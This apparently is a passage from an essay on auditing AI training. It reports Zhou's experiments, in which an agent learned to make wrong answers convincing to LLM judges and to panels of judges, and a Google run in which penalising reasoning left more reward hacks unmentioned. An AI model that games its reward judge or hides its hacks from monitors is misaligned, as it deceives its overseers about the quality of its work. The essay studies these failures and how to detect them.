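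When Zhou also trained the same model with a reward for correct answers, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy stayed almost the same. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the training method.

The gap can't exceed $1-a$, because a judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers, so a large gap is possible only when accuracy is low. Zhou calls this a falsifiable bound, but it is mostly arithmetic. To keep accuracy low, Zhou made the agent answer in a short format with its usual reasoning turned off. When the agent could reason at length, it got about 84% right on a related set of problems, and the gap was only 0.09. On a set of factual questions where the agent started at 89% accuracy, the judge's acceptance rate stayed below the agent's accuracy.

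Exploitation did not always occur when accuracy was low. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3, a model from a different family, as both agent and judge. The judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of the five runs and did not rise in the other two. Randomness in training determined whether the agent found the judge's weakness.

This is only partly an external audit by the three tests at the start. The system couldn't learn from the hidden answers, and Zhou had full access to the training, but Zhou also ran it. An outsider would have to persuade a developer to grant the same access.

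### Why a panel of judges may not be independent

Developers could try to solve the problem by using several judges. Zhou had models from other families and of other sizes assess the trained agent's answers. Only the first judge in the table had supplied the reward during training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3, 4B (the agent's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
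| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of the first three, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The figures come from the training run, out of three, in which the panel did best. Across all three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

Judges from different companies can fail together. Suppose three judges each accept half of all wrong answers. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. But suppose half the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge independently accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. Each judge still accepts half the wrong answers overall, but all three now accept the same wrong answer 36.5% of the time. Adding a fourth judge of the same kind would reduce this only to 33%. If the agent then learns to make every wrong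 answer look plausible, all three judges will accept 73% of them.

More generally, let $p_i$ be the share of wrong answers that judge $i$ accepts, on a panel of $n$ judges. If every judge is more likely to accept more plausible answers, and plausibility is all that their errors have in common, then

$$\Pr(\text{all } n \text{ judges accept a wrong answer}) \ge p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

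The left side is how often the whole panel is wrong, and the right side is how often it would be wrong if the judges' errors were independent. Changing the voting rule doesn't solve this, because under any rule where an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer, making the answer more plausible never lowers its chance of passing.

Zhou's figures broadly fit this account. If the three judges had erred independently at their individual rates, all three would have accepted about 24% of the wrong answers before training. In fact, all three accepted 44%. After training, these figures were 47% and 55%. By then, the panel failed mostly because each judge accepted so many wrong answers, and less because the judges agreed more than chance would predict. But a single change in the agent's answers had raised all three error rates. Of 255 wrong answers that all three judges newly accepted,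 117 were for problems on which none of them had accepted the agent's earlier answer.

Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73% in three runs. A larger judge that had played no part in the reward went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%, and accuracy did not change. Adding judges to the reward had trained the agent to write more widely convincing mistakes. A program that runs code or a person who measures something in the world would be a better addition to a panel, because their errors needn't depend on how plausible an answer looks.

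### Making the judge answer first

The judge solved 93% of the problems correctly when it couldn't see the agent's answer. Telling it to solve each problem before scoring didn't help much, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the agent's, and counted the agent's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, or about one of the roughly 90 wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems.

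Zhou concludes that seeing a finished answer sways the judge, and that having the judge commit to its own answer first prevents this. This probably explains much of the improvement, but the acceptance rule also changed. The first judge could give any score, while the second could accept an answer only by producing a matching one. In the runs with Gemma as the agent, the model that solved problems independently also had up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning, compared with 256 for the judge that scored a finished answer, so some of the improvement in those runs may have come from the extra reasoning.

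A judge that solves each problem itself and accepts only matching answers will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, and agents can't easily raise that limit. When Zhou used independent solving as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The new reward kept the judge from being fooled, but the agent's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

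A serious limitation of the method is that the judge must be able to do the task. In a test on programming problems, Zhou picked the program the judge liked best out of 16 and measured the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the share that passed hidden tests. Having the judge solve the problem first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. An agent has the most room to fool a judge on tasks the agent usually gets wrong, and the judge often can't do those tasks either. Research reports and short stories also have no single answer for the judge to match.

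### When a check becomes part of the reward

A check can lose its value even if nobody intends to train on it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Developers read this reasoning partly to catch cheating, as in the experiment by Baker and others.

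The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone monitoring only those terms would have thought the penalty was working. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

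This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the reward had no access to the reasoning, and the model in that run discussed hacks about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though the comparison covers only two runs. The reasoning was still of some use, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, but developers could no longer use the number of mentions to tell whether hacking was becoming more or less common.

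An audit loses some independence when developers use its results to choose which model to release, though less than when the results affect the reward directly. Suppose developers train 20 versions of an agent, each of which gives good answers 50% of the time, and an auditor checks 200 answers from each. By luck alone, the best-scoring version will appear to give good answers about 57% of the time. If the developers release that version and publish its score, they will overstate its quality, even though they never trained on the audit labels. The auditor can correct this by drawing a new sample from the chosen version, provided the developers don't then choose again.

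### Who could audit a training run?

Anyone can open an account on a video site and see what it recommends, but a training run happens inside a company, and the public sees only the finished model. An outsider who tests that model may find that it flatters people or invents rules, but usually can't tell whether a judge rewarded it for doing so.

To find out whether the judge's false-positive rate had risen, an auditor would need the judge itself, including its instructions and any rubric, and a random sample of the agent's answers from several points in training. The auditor would also need a record of every change to the judge and the labels behind each one. The auditor could then have people assess the sample or check it against a reliable answer key. Much of this material could be gone by the time a model is released, unless the developer had agreed in advance to keep it.

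Outside testing currently seems to focus on what finished models can do. The table of contents of Google's report has headings for independent external testing under chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. It has none under the assessments of critical capabilities for loss of control, though outsiders may have contributed in other ways.

Some outside evaluators are getting closer to the training itself. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common in a model. Apollo is an independent evaluation organization, but people from OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, and Apollo has also announced a pilot with OpenAI "towards embedded evaluations". Working inside a company gives evaluators better access but may make them more dependent on its goodwill.

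New audit rules in the United States could help, but it isn't clear that they will cover judges. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). An auditor of internal controls might ask who can change a judge and whether anyone keeps test answers out of training. That would be useful, but a company could answer both questions well and still use a judge that accepts 90% of wrong answers.

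Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If those audits mainly check whether a developer has followed its own safety policies, they will examine reward judges only where the policies mention them, and a developer could easily leave the judges out.

Europe may have a more direct route. Peers records that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, which brings it under the audit and data-access rules. OpenAI will have to assess risks from the design of the service and its "related systems, including algorithmic systems". A reward that teaches a chatbot to flatter its users could plausibly count as a source of such risk, as the feed's design did in TikTok's case, but it is not yet clear whether auditors or regulators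 will read the law that way.

### Cost, secrecy and narrow measures

Whether an outside audit is worth its cost depends partly on the size of the error it needs to find. A random sample of a few hundred answers is enough to expose an error as large as the one in Zhou's experiment. Detecting a judge that is wrong 3% more often than last year would take thousands of labels, and developers could reasonably argue that the money would be better spent elsewhere. Audits are also expensive when experts have to read long technical answers, though the size thresholds in Europe and Illinois spare small companies. Public regulators may struggle to hire people who understand the training.

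Developers also have good reasons to keep a judge's rubric and weights secret. Either could help a competitor, and someone who knows exactly what the judge overlooks can write outputs that exploit it. Auditors could work on the company's premises and publish error rates without the underlying material, much as Article 40 lets companies protect trade secrets. The developer, in turn, shouldn't see the auditor's test answers, at least until the auditor has stopped using them. An auditor is independent mostly in name if the company chooses the sample, supplies the labels and approves the report.

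The objection about narrow measures is harder to answer. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir note that it was unclear whether that covered all such videos on the platform. Similarly, a developer could publish a judge's low false-positive rate on mathematics but use the judge mainly to score essays. Even Zhou's hidden check covered only final answers, so it would have passed a correct answer with nonsensical reasoning.

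Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing the tasks themselves, sampling from what the judge actually scores and changing the questions each year. They can't remove it, because any audit has to measure something specific. A good result on a narrow check is therefore weak evidence that a judge is sound, but a bad result is much more informative. A judge that accepts 94% of answers when only 20% are correct is unfit to supply the reward for those answers, however well it does on everything else.
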